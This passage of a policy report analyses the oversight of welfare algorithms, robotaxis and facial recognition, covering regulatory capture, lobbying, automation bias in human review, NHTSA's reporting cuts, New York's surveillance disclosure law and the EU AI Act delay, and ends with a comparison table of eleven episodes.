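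Selecting whom to investigate can also spare honest people an intrusion. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant. A good model would let officials leave most applicants alone. The city also hoped that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The project cost roughly €535,000, so if the savings forecast had been right, it would have paid for itself in about three months.

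The secrecy that governments ask for is harder to defend. A fraudster who knew the exact threshold for a suspicious bank transfer could stay just below it, so some details may need protection. But Amsterdam published the characteristics that Smart Check used and gave reporters several versions of the model. In the SyRI case, secrecy was the main reason the judges struck down the Dutch government's law.

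The governments' best argument may be that people are biased too. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The Smart Check model developed much the same bias in its pilot, but ending it did not remove the caseworkers' bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why officials hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

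A prejudiced caseworker affects the people whose cases they handle, while a faulty formula can send false debts to hundreds of thousands. This difference in scale partly explains why algorithms get more scrutiny, but it is a better reason to be careful with software than to leave caseworkers unchecked. After dropping Smart Check, Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

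## Regulatory capture: how to test for it

Officials and ministers made the main decisions behind Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, so neither is a good example of an industry steering its own regulator. Companies have been much more active in the politics of robotaxis and facial recognition. Critics often call the results regulatory capture, but showing that a company lobbied is far easier than showing that its lobbying turned the rules against the public.

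### Why a small group can outbid the public

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry can supply both. In return it may get a subsidy, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products or help in fixing prices. One of Stigler's examples was America's oil import quotas, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. The quotas were worth a great deal to each oil company, but they cost each of roughly 200 million Americans only about $25 a year, too little to make most of them study oil policy or change their vote.

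Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances, because trucks could easily take that business. States with longer average rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, as did states with more farm trucks and better roads. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but it can't show that the railroads' lobbying caused it.

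ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits Stigler with opening regulation to political analysis but rejects the conclusion that regulation always does more harm than good.

### What would prove capture

Stigler thought researchers could work out the real purpose of a law from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this much too easy, because almost every rule makes somebody better off. In their definition, the industry must steer regulation repeatedly, and by its own intent and action. To establish capture, a critic should:

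- set out a view of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is often the hardest of these to settle. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between measuring it by what majorities repeatedly vote for and measuring it by economic welfare. The choice matters for robotaxis because a measure based on San Francisco voters' opinions would have counted the 2023 expansion against the public interest, while one based on injuries might have counted it in favour. Engstrom (2013) adds that anyone claiming capture has to say what policy would otherwise have been, which is difficult.

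Persuasive evidence of capture can still fall short, as a letter from 1892 shows. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the railroad commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only the prediction of a lawyer with a stake in the matter.

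Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airline between 1938 and Stigler's article, does not quite meet their standard. They think it probably comes closer than any other American case, but they still find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy. They accept that so strict a standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely write down that they are acting against the public.

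Tests for regulatory capture should be strict because accusations of capture can be self-serving. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) compares the views of interest groups involved in 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when all the groups used the same definition. Companies can also make the accusation to oppose rules they dislike.

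Capture can also weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". One method they mention is pre-emption, as when federal banking regulators overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Carpenter and Moss also think most capture is "weak", meaning that the public would still be worse off with no regulation. In those cases it makes more sense to repair the regulator than to abolish it.

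James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, in the same book, is that officials who constantly meet people from an industry, or admire them, may come to see problems as the industry does, without any bargain and without noticing the change. This is hard to prove, because the officials sincerely believe in their decisions. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if companies set out to shape officials' outlook for their own benefit and the public lost as a result.

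### How AI companies try to influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a list of possible routes of influence and asked which mattered most in American AI policy.

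| Route | Interviews that mentioned it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that depend on industry for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train a model |
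| Status, a form of cultural capture | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the people who really understand its risks |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

The experts disagreed about how much it matters when staff move between government and industry. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected a problem once there were rules to interpret. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

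These counts measure how often experts considered a route important, not how well it worked, and the sample was small and not random. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have had trouble agreeing on what counted as a move away from the public interest.

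*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were the evasion of existing laws and narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation". The study shows that these tactics are common, but their use does not establish capture, because a company that complains about red tape may persuade nobody or may be right.

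One common theory, "information capture", predicts that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of it on 2,664 public comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' interviews, where information overload came up in only one. But public comments don't show what companies tell officials in private, and private meetings were among the experts' main concerns.

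### Robotaxi lobbying in California and New York

In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco after a multi-million-dollar surge in industry lobbying, according to 404 Media. The industry won again soon afterwards, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a safety operator in every driverless truck.

Both decisions are reasonable candidates for capture, because the industry lobbied and then got what it wanted over strong objections. But that sequence can't prove that lobbying changed anyone's mind. At least one commissioner who voted for the expansion thought the cars could make roads safer, and Waymo's later crash record gives that view some support. The DMV also suspended Cruise soon afterward, so the state was not consistently lenient.

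Waymo's lobbying in New York failed when Governor Hochul withdrew her robotaxi proposal. The company had spent at least $1.8 million since 2019 lobbying the governor, legislators and city officials, according to a Politico figure cited in heise online's *Waymo*. Streetsblog (2026) puts Waymo's lobbying in the state at $1.1 million for the first half of 2026.

Uber did much better in the same state budget, which included most of the changes it wanted to car insurance law. Uber and a group it funded, Citizens for Affordable Rates, together reported $13.8 million in lobbying during those six months. The group spent almost $12 million more to support Hochul's primary campaign. The total was about 23 times Waymo's.

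Uber's campaign is unusually well documented. At least five of the six people who gave "testimonials" in one television advertisement had professional acting credits. When Hochul's press office sent Streetsblog talking points defending the plan, an Uber spokesperson was still copied on the emails. Legislators then narrowed the definition of a serious injury, so some crash victims can no longer sue for pain and suffering. They also barred drivers more than half at fault from recovering damages.

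The insurance changes come closer to capture than either California decision, since the law changed in Uber's favour after a large and well-documented campaign. But it is still uncertain whether they were against the public interest. Some injured people lost the right to sue, while other New Yorkers may pay less for insurance. If premiums don't fall over the next few years, the case for calling this capture will be much stronger.

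Low spending alone does not explain Waymo's failure in New York. Exxon Mobil was the state's second-largest lobbying spender in 2012, and the governor still declined to allow fracking. Waymo also faced organised opponents, including unions, street safety advocates and a drivers' guild that Uber supports. At the federal level, Waymo wants a faster route to driverless services and Uber wants a staggered introduction, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, over twice as much as a year earlier. A rival with its own money and lobbyists makes it harder for any one company to buy the rules it wants.

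The drivers' victory in New York deserves the same scrutiny as a company's would. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can also shape rules to their own advantage. To establish capture, a critic would still have to show that keeping robotaxis out harmed the public and that the drivers' pressure caused Hochul to retreat.

### Facewatch and the British data regulator

Police forces sometimes get facial recognition for free, as New Orleans did from Project NOLA. The police then don't have to ask a council for money, so the council loses one chance to refuse. But neither that case nor Biometrica's offer to Milwaukee is good evidence of capture, because Project NOLA's alerts began without any change in New Orleans's rules and Milwaukee's police dropped their plan.

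The case of Facewatch, a British company that supplies live facial recognition to shops, is better documented. In early 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was investigating the company. According to Big Brother Watch's *Serious questions for Home Office Ministers over facial recognition lobbying* (2023), Chris Philp, the policing minister, met Facewatch in private, and the minutes record a plan for officials to write to the ICO.

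Emails that the ICO (2023) later released show that on February 28 a Home Office official asked whether the ICO had changed its position on Facewatch, and asked again six days later. On March 10 the official wrote that Philp thought it would be inappropriate to intervene but would write to John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, about how seriously the government took retail crime. The official offered to "head that off" if the ICO was about to do something "in Facewatch's favour". A week later an ICO employee replied that the outcome was imminent. By March 31 the ICO had told the parties its decision and published advice for companies with similar products. The ICO confirmed that Edwards had decided to close the investigation.

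The emails are good evidence that a minister's staff put pressure on an independent regulator after he met the company, but they don't establish that the pressure worked. The ICO may have been about to close the case anyway. It says it never received a formal letter, although it did discuss Facewatch informally with the Home Office. The ICO withheld its notes of those meetings and some of its legal advice, so outsiders can't compare its view of the case before and after the pressure began.

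### ID.me's fraud estimate

Welfare agencies also buy technology from companies that benefit when officials worry about fraud. One is ID.me, an American firm that verifies people's identities online, partly through facial recognition. In June 2021 its chief executive, Blake Hall, said the country had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Congress's auditors later put the figure at no more than $135 billion.

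Democrats on a House committee found that the $400 billion estimate relied on figures that did not exist when ID.me first published it, according to Bloomberg Law's *ID.me Overstated Jobless Fraud to Win Contracts, House Finds* (2022). At a meeting in April 2021, the company had also told the IRS that people were waiting about two hours for verification. CyberScoop reports that the average wait that month was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 state unemployment services that used ID.me. The IRS began using the company after that meeting.

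Hall denied exploiting a national crisis for the company's benefit. Federal News Network reported that a spokesperson pointed to officials in five states who credited ID.me with helping to prevent billions of dollars in fraud. Taylor (2024) stood by the $400 billion estimate in the company's testimony to another House committee.

At least 25 state agencies spent nearly $45 million on ID.me, but the dates suggest that Hall's claim was not the main reason. The 21 state services were already using the company two months before he made it. They had an obvious need, because benefit claims had surged while many government offices were closed or had limited hours. The waiting-time figure is stronger evidence of influence, since the IRS heard it shortly before it started using ID.me, but it is unclear whether the correct figure would have changed the agency's decision.

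ID.me also doesn't fit the definition of capture well, because the agencies were its customers, not its regulators. A company that misleads a customer may win a contract it doesn't deserve without any change to the rules.

### Does public attention make capture harder?

Stigler's theory implies that an industry gets its way most easily when the people who pay don't notice. His own evidence, however, bears more on how easily those people can organise. He studied when American states began to license various occupations. Licensing lets existing members of an occupation keep out competitors. Veterinarians had an unusually well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, who could combine to oppose licensing. States with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later. The farmers were better informed than a barber's customers, and also much easier to organise.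 Stigler's results for licensing were weak overall, so this is only modest support for his theory.

The contrast in New York fits the theory too. An Albany insider told Streetsblog that the public still has "the upper hand" on tangible issues such as data centers, but not on issues that are harder to understand, like Uber's insurance changes. Most people can picture a driverless taxi, but few know the legal definition of a serious injury. However, Uber also spent far more than Waymo, and the two companies faced different opponents, so we can't tell from this one budget how much public attention mattered.

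California's commission approved the robotaxi expansion in 2023 despite open distrust. In Milwaukee, public opposition made the police abandon their plans for Biometrica's software. The police chief needed the cooperation of the residents who objected, while California's commissioners did not answer to San Francisco's voters.

Written protests may have little effect on regulators. Tran and colleagues left mass-comment campaigns out of their analysis because earlier research had found that such comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Officials also can't be sure that apparent public opinion is genuine. During the insurance fight, New York legislators received form emails supporting Hochul's plan in the names of people who had never sent them, including some who were dead.

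*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the opposite, that distrust can help an industry. Public anxiety about AI pushes lawmakers to act quickly, and because they know little about the technology, they turn to the companies for advice. This is plausible, and ID.me's rise is partly similar, although the alarm there was about fraud, not AI. Still, Wei and colleagues' experts worried much more about weak or missing rules than hasty ones.

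### Agreement, ignorance and politics

Officials may adopt an industry's position because they think it is right. Wei and colleagues stress that companies often have information regulators need, so contact between them can improve a rule. For example, an official may learn from a Waymo engineer that a safety requirement contains a mistake, and change it.

Lack of expertise can produce the same results as capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even without corruption, regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know much more than they do. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how Facebook enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that officials sometimes let technology companies break rules for ten years because they lacked the understanding and capacity to enforce them. The companies benefited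 at the public's expense without anyone having to influence the officials. Hiring engineers might help a lot with this problem, whereas limits on lobbying would do little.

Sometimes elected politicians simply choose the policy an industry wants. Hochul and Newsom both answered to voters, as did the Texas legislators who took robotaxi regulation away from cities in 2017. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when it comes through elected politicians than when a regulator relaxes its own rules, because voters have some chance to approve or punish it. Stigler would be less reassured, since he thought politicians themselves sold the favours and voters rarely knew enough to object. Uber's campaign spending lends his view some support. The SELF DRIVE Act is also hard to judge, because an industry group campaigned for it but its supporters in Congress may sincerely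 prefer a single national standard.

Dated records are the best way to separate these explanations from capture. A researcher would want an official's draft from before the company got involved, the company's request, and a final decision that follows the request without new evidence to justify it. The Facewatch emails show the pressure and the outcome, but they don't include the regulator's earlier draft.

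## Oversight that exists mainly on paper

Oversight can weaken even if nobody lobbies a regulator or repeals a law. Reviewers may miss a system's errors, and a safety agency may receive fewer reports and employ fewer people to read them. Police can publish a policy that leaves out what the public most needs to know, and legislators can postpone a legal requirement just before it takes effect.

### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

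Officials who use algorithms often promise that a person will make the final decision. Keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Britain's welfare department relies on this safeguard for the model that scores requests for benefit advances.

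Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They accept wrong recommendations, a tendency called automation bias, and also reject good ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

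More recent experiments help explain when reviewers defer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. The mark was always wrong by three points, as some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and told the rest that an AI had.

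When the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 points from the correct one on average, and the gap was about 0.3 points, or 22%, larger when it was attributed to an AI. The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. If welfare caseworkers behave the same way, they will correct a machine's mistakes less than a colleague's when those mistakes hurt the claimant, as a false fraud flag does. But marking an invented exercise is very different from investigating fraud, and nobody's income depended on the teachers' answers.

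The AI label was also the smaller part of the problem. Even when teachers were checking a colleague's work with the correct answers in front of them, they left an error nearly half as large as the original. Much of the weakness of human review may therefore come from starting with an existing answer, whether a person or an AI produced it.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI mainly because they considered it competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the teachers rated the marker's competence only after giving their own marks, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague.

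In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They made fewer corrections when flagging an error meant extra work, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A caseworker who must write a justification only when they disagree with a risk score has the same reason to let errors through.

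Reviewers may also notice a problem and go along with it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

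The warning made little difference. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the model was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. Someone choosing by coin toss would have agreed with the model about half the time, so participants were not obeying it blindly. They did have a financial reason to follow the discriminatory advice, because the researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory models were more accurate (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

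Deference was much stronger in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified men of different races for 16 occupations, with help from simulated AI models. Without AI, or with a neutral model, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a severely biased model, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The equal qualifications probably explain part of the difference from the European study, because they gave participants no obvious reason to overrule the model.

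### Distrust can make a better reviewer

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. Attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. In Greece, the extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though some differences between groups were uncertain. Neither study randomly assigned people's attitudes, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as being more careful in general. Still, the evidence suggests that low trust in AI helps a reviewer catch errors, so an office that chooses enthusiasts to supervise a new system may miss more of its mistakes.

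Public distrust can still contribute indirectly to weak oversight, because it gives officials a reason to promise human review whether or not it works. Green argues that such promises make flawed algorithms easier to adopt and shift the blame for errors from agencies and software companies to front-line staff. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) finds a similar promise in a public register entry for Avola, a tool that supports decisions about benefits. The entry emphasises that caseworkers have the final say, which the researchers call a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because staff may treat the output as objective. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, since the researchers analysed the register and not the caseworkers' decisions.

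A better test is to look at what reviewers do. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether review is nominal partly by how often staff reject a system's recommendations. This measure is useful, but a low rejection rate is ambiguous. If a model is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will reject only 2% of its recommendations, but a careless reviewer might also reject 2%, and the wrong ones. An agency can tell the two apart by including cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using X-ray machines that sometimes add an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag.

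Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

### Fewer crash reports and fewer staff

A reviewer at least sees the individual decision. A national regulator depends on what companies report, and since 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety agency, has ordered them to report crashes involving driverless cars and Level 2 driver assistance. In April 2025 the agency announced an amended order, which took effect that June and made three main cuts:

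- Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because someone had to tow a vehicle away. They must still report it if it involved a death, a hospital visit, an airbag or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.
- They can leave out minor crashes of driverless cars that cause no more than $1,000 of property damage.
- They have five days to report a serious crash, where they previously had one.

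NHTSA therefore still hears about the worst robotaxi crashes, and it loses more information about driver assistance. But minor crashes can reveal a problem earlier because there are more of them, so dropping reports of the least damaging ones removes some early warning. Suppose a fleet normally has one injury crash and 25 minor ones a year. If a software change doubled both rates, a second injury crash could easily be chance, while a rise from 25 minor crashes to 50 would be hard to attribute to chance.

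The agency also lost people who could analyse the reports. In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed staff from the agency's small office for vehicle automation. Reuters reported later that year that more than a quarter of the agency's employees were leaving, most by accepting incentives to resign. A smaller staff can still open investigations, but it will have to be more selective or take longer over each one.

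### New federal rules for driverless cars

NHTSA has since become more active on robotaxis. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for the first federal requirements on how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and write tests for them so manufacturers can tell whether their cars pass. The plans followed Waymo's trouble with roadworks and school buses.

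These requirements could fill a large gap, since federal standards have mostly covered a vehicle's equipment and left driving to the human. But the agency planned to begin by asking for comments, and Morrison aims to finish by the end of President Trump's term, in January 2029. Waymo wants 20,000 cars on the road more than a year before then.

Removing old rules will probably be quicker. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement, and it is considering doing the same for mirrors in cars that no human will drive. These changes do not in themselves weaken oversight, because a passenger in the back seat has no use for a pedal, and Morrison says the car would still have to meet the same performance requirements.

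The change could, however, reduce the government's control over who may deploy a new design. American manufacturers generally certify their own compliance with federal standards and need no approval before selling a car. An exemption from those standards is an unusual case in which they do need approval. Zoox applied for one, and its approval came with a cap and an expiry date. Once the standards no longer assume a human driver, companies like Zoox may not need an exemption, and the agency would then lose the chance to attach such limits.

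Techdirt, a site openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, reports that Tesla deployed its Cybercab in Austin without going through the exemption process, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. The Cybercab is a robotaxi designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, took the investigation as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". The investigation is a good test of whether NHTSA will enforce the process, but it began after the cars were already on the road.

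| Federal power | What has changed since early 2025 | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | NHTSA granted Zoox a limited exemption and proposed rules that would make some exemptions unnecessary | Little change yet, but probably weaker later |
| Obtain information | Companies report fewer crashes and have longer to report serious ones | Weaker |
| Stop | Recall powers remain, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla, but with fewer staff | Same legal power, less capacity |
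| Compensate | None of these steps gives crash victims a new route to compensation | No change |

Overall, federal oversight was probably somewhat weaker in late 2026 than at the start of 2025. The agency has lost information and staff, and the competency standards are still only a plan. If it finishes and enforces them, oversight of robotaxis could become stronger than before, but that would not restore the missing reports about driver assistance.

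The cuts went ahead even though most Americans were uncomfortable with driverless cars throughout this period. Following public opinion would have meant tighter rules, so low public trust is a poor explanation for the cuts. In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation paired the first competency standards with the removal of "unnecessary barriers" and presented the strategy as a way to secure American leadership. The newer safety measures respond mainly to particular incidents.

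### What New York's police must disclose

New York City has tried to control police surveillance through disclosure. Its Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. Before using a new one, the NYPD must publish a draft policy and let the public comment. The inspector general for the NYPD, who works in the city's Department of Investigation, audits whether the police follow their policies. But the law gives neither the inspector general nor the city council a vote on whether police may use a technology, so it covers only one of the four powers, information.

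In 2022 the inspector general found that the police had published policies, but that these were repetitive and too vague to support a full audit. The policies also grouped different technologies together, so outsiders could not tell what each one did. The police rejected most of the inspector general's recommendations. In 2025 the council responded with Local Law 56, which requires a separate policy for each technology and more detail about which outside agencies receive the data.

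The NYPD revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply. *Facial Recognition: Impact and Use Policy* (2026) names the department's two suppliers and lists six permitted purposes, including identifying witnesses and people who cannot identify themselves. The department has used the technology since 2011, compares images with arrest and parole photographs, and says it does no live scanning. In response to public comments, it removed the draft's false claim that facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence.

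But the policy does not include the number of searches, matches, arrests or mistakes. The police may search pictures from outside their own collection if three senior officials approve, and readers cannot learn how often this happens. The same officials decide whether any unforeseen use is lawful. The department does not seek court permission to search, and it investigates alleged misuse internally. On data sharing, the policy still refers to "partnering law enforcement and city agencies" without naming any, although the department says no outside body has direct access to its facial recognition data.

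The NYPD's main safeguard for facial recognition is human review. A trained investigator compares the software's candidate matches with the original picture, other investigators check the result, and a supervisor gives final approval. A match counts only as a lead, and the department says it has never arrested anyone based on facial recognition alone. It also cites these reviewers when it dismisses concerns about racial bias.

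How much three reviews achieve depends on whether they are independent. If each reviewer would wrongly accept 20% of false matches and judged every picture afresh, all three would accept only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If the second and third reviewers trusted the first, the figure would stay at 20%. The policy does not require later reviewers to work without knowing the earlier conclusion. Their task is also difficult because the software has already picked out the faces that look most like the suspect's. The department could publish how often later reviewers overturn earlier conclusions. This would help outsiders judge the safeguard and would reveal nothing about any case.

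Distrust of the police helped create this law. The bill had been stalled since 2017, and the council passed it in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The 2025 amendment strengthened it. New York's oversight has grown from very little, but five years of disclosure still left the public unable to tell how often the police search for a face or how often those searches are wrong.

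### Europe's delay and its new ban

The EU's AI Act goes much further than disclosure. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses welfare eligibility, screens job applicants or searches stored footage for faces. Developers must manage risks, test their data, keep records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The duties for these uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

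Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of the postponed provisions requires that people who oversee a high-risk system remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains.

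When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it argued that preparations were late. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into specific tests, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce those duties. The Commission said that starting on time would have made compliance costlier and less certain. These are serious reasons, because a duty that nobody knows how to meet or check would also have existed mostly on paper.

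The lack of technical standards justifies delaying some of the EU AI Act's duties better than others. A company may need a standard to know whether its model is accurate enough, but it can register the model in a public database without one. The European Commission also caused some of the delay by missing its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Postponing the duties removed much of the pressure on everyone who was behind schedule.

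The harm from the delay may continue after the duties begin, because a later start lets more systems onto the market first. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply. A claimant whose welfare office buys a scoring system in 2027 could wait three years for protections originally due in 2026.

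The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which create fake naked or sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban applies from December 2, 2026, a year before the postponed duties. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal, but legislators added it after Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of women and children around the start of 2026, causing an international outcry.

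Public anger probably helped produce the ban. The victims were easy to identify, the harm needed no technical explanation, and few politicians wanted to defend the product. There is no comparable sign that distrust caused the delay. Civil liberties groups opposed the delay, and the Commission cited standards, enforcement and cost as its reasons. A ban on one kind of app was also much simpler to write than a test of whether a welfare model is accurate and fair. Few voters will see a developer's risk assessment, so legislators could postpone these assessments with much less fear of an outcry.

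## What separated the outcomes: a comparison of the cases

Visible harm and sympathetic victims helped get nudification apps banned in Europe, but they don't explain why Milwaukee's police gave up facial recognition without any new scandal, or why New Orleans's police bypassed the city council. Comparing cases across the three technologies helps show which other features mattered.

### Eleven episodes

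The table records six features of each episode. "Weight" means how much trouble the people harmed could cause for officials, through votes, organisation or money. "Higher government" is the level above the city or agency where the dispute arose, unless the national government ran the system itself.

| Episode | Permit someone can withdraw | Harm visible and traceable | Weight of those harmed | Who would miss it | Easy to go round a ban | Higher government | Outcome and how long it lasted |
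|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Some riders | No | Divided | Suspension; over 13 months, until GM closed the service |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Yes | Yes | High | Many riders | No | Favours robotaxis | Freeway ban only; since November 2026 |
| New York's robotaxi plan, 2026 | None issued | Foreseeable job losses | High | No riders yet | No | In favour, then withdrew | Paid driverless rides still not allowed |
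| San Francisco facial recognition ban | No | No | Low | Police | Yes | No clear position | Ban in force for over 7 years, with at least five violations |
| New Orleans facial recognition ban | No | No | Low | Police | Yes | State police ran searches | Reversed after 19 months |
| Milwaukee facial recognition | No | No | Medium | Police | Yes | Had weakened local control | Police moratorium; since February 2026, no end date |
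| London live facial recognition | No | Partly | Low | Police | No ban to test | In favour | Growth for 10 years without a specific law |
| SyRI | No | No | Low | Officials | Yes | Ran the system | Struck down after 6 years; similar projects continued |
| Robodebt | No | Yes | Low | Officials | No | Ran the system | Averaging stopped after about 4 years |
| Universal Credit advances model | No | No | Low | Officials | No ban to test | Ran the system | Still running after 5 years |
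| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No, but a pilot with set conditions | Measured by the city | Low | Officials | Not tested | Not involved | Ended after about 8 months |

### How the coding works: Cruise and New Orleans

The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit without going to court. The harm was visible because a camera recorded a Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, and traceable because engineers could link the movement to software that every Cruise car ran. The weight of those harmed is medium because anyone who walked in San Francisco could imagine being the victim and city officials spoke up for residents, but the city had no vote on the permit. Some riders would miss the service, though Cruise had sold rides around the clock across the city for less than 11 weeks and Waymo offered an alternative. Cruise would have struggled to evade the suspension, since anyone can see that a car has no driver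 and the police could impound it. The state counts as divided because one of its agencies had approved the expansion that another cut short.

New Orleans gets the opposite code on almost every feature. Its police needed no permit, so the council could only pass an ordinance and hope that officers obeyed. The harm was hard to see because police reports left out the face matching, and people the software misidentified might never find out. Those people had little political influence because most were suspects or strangers to one another. Both the police and residents frightened by the rise in killings would miss the technology. A detective could get around the ban by emailing a photograph to someone else. The state's position counts as favourable because its own police ran the searches.

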